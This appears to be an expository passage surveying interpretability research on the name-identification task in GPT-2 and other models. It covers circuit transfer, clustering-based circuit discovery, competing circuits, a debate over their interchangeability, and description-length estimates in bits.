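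In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared seven versions of the task, including both name orders, three people instead of two, an extra sentence, a passive form ("John was given a drink by"), and letters instead of names ("Person X and Person Y"). They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested it on related versions. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the version's own circuit by more than the normal variation between samples.

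In 21 comparisons, circuits transferred in both directions in 3 cases, in one direction in 14 and in neither in 4. A one-way transfer can mean that one circuit contains the other. The team regards failure in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, and the circuits for names and letters failed to transfer in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit had a faithfulness of 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit.

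The borrowed circuits did worse but still reproduced more than half of the behaviour. The same rule might also need different circuits in the two cases, because with letters the word "Person" appears before each label, so the model has to ignore that repetition and look one token further on. The failed transfers show that one circuit doesn't explain every version equally well, but they don't identify a heuristic.

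Standard search methods would hide such differences because they average each connection's importance over all the examples before choosing a circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing the name task with a task of continuing repeated sequences. The circuit they found in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks, but the circuit for sequences alone scored −0.47 on names, so a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms.

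Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, estimates how much every connection matters for each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and then searches for one circuit per group. Given a mixture of names and letters, with only the number of groups specified as two, the method separated them in all three models. For versions whose circuits had transferred in at least one direction, the results were not consistently clearer than with random groups. The team treats the groups as hypotheses to test. The method is attractive for language because it needs no proposed algorithm, but every example still needs a right answer and a wrong one to compare.

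### Are different circuits interchangeable?

The original study also contains a good causal test. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by copying the heads' outputs from other sentences. Let *p* be 1 if the copied position is right and −1 if it is the other name's. Let *t* be 1 if the copied name is right, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the other name. The lead of "Mary" over "John" was then approximately

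2.31*p* + 0.99*t*.

Position therefore matters more than identity. When position and identity both pointed to the wrong person, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". A flexible alignment map can fit this task perfectly even to untrained models, but that problem doesn't arise here, because the team copied the heads' actual outputs and trained no map. The experiment shows that the model uses the location of the repeated name, though there may be ways to do the task without these heads.

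There seem to be many ways to pick the right name in a sentence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which searched GPT-2 twenty times, describes two circuits for this task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time with all connections outside it set to zero, yet the two shared only 96 connections. Another search found a circuit with only three connections.

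When the team removed the first circuit from the model and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing. The remaining network still included more than nine tenths of the second circuit. Either the few connections the two circuits share are crucial in that setting, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the circuit shows what its parts can do, but not necessarily what they normally do. Chen and colleagues believe that several mechanisms coexist when the model runs normally.

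Two other studies from 2026 disagree about what such differences mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied sequence copying instead of the name task, using five Pythia models that should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". It repeated part of the work on subject–verb agreement. The team extracted 75 copying circuits from inputs made of rare or common tokens. The circuits looked specialized, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between conditions did not disrupt the answers either. The team concluded that the circuits were different samples of the same mechanism. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate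 rules, so they can detect one when it exists.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used the name task in GPT-2 small to ask whether two competent analysts would give regulators the same account of the model. The study varied seven choices, such as how to ablate parts and how to score a circuit. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. The most common account placed the mechanism in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still differed on whether the mechanism was in the early, middle or late layers.

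To test whether the circuits were interchangeable anyway, Mahale checked whether they got the same sentences right. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of sentences even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The circuits agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not equivalent versions of one mechanism and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

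The evidence is weaker than it looks. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size. Circuits that are close to guessing will agree no more than chance predicts. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger circuits, so their errors fell on different sentences. But two incomplete copies of one mechanism could also make different errors, because each lacks different supporting parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested interchangeability more directly, but they used other tasks and models and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method, so both could be right about what they studied.

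Neither result shows whether the mechanism is a heuristic, because interchangeable circuits could all implement the repeated-name rule. A more useful test would compare the competing circuits on sentences where that rule and the subject rule give different answers, after restoring any connections those sentences need.

Other kinds of network may use different procedures. Mamba is a network design that carries information forward in a running state. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a Mamba model with 370 million parameters shifts each name one position forward and performs the key step in the hidden state of its 39th layer.

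### What could be measured in bits

The studies above give circuit sizes in heads or connections, which can be roughly converted to description lengths. Specifying which 26 of 144 heads are in a circuit takes about 95 bits. Specifying 1,158 of the roughly 32,500 connections in GPT-2 small takes about 7,200 bits, and specifying three takes 42. These figures cover only the list of parts. Describing what the parts compute would also require counting their weights or explaining them briefly, and the model uses the same weights for other text. The circuit with three connections is therefore not necessarily the simplest explanation.

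The answers are easier to compress, because either rule can be stated in one line. The repeated-name rule is probably shorter, because the subject rule needs some grammar to identify the subject. If so, compression on the templates alone would favour the rule that describes English less well. Once the data included enough sentences in which both names appear twice, the subject rule would compress the data better despite its extra length.

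Researchers could also measure how well a rule describes the model's own choices, including its mistakes. Suppose the rule is "GPT-2 small prefers the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". On the template sentences, 0.7 per cent of the model's choices are exceptions, and recording them takes about 0.06 bits per sentence. When both names appear twice, the exceptions rise to 23.4 per cent and recording them takes 0.79 bits, not much less than the 1 bit needed with no rule. Since the model does better when the receiver comes first, a rule that included the order of the names should need fewer bits.
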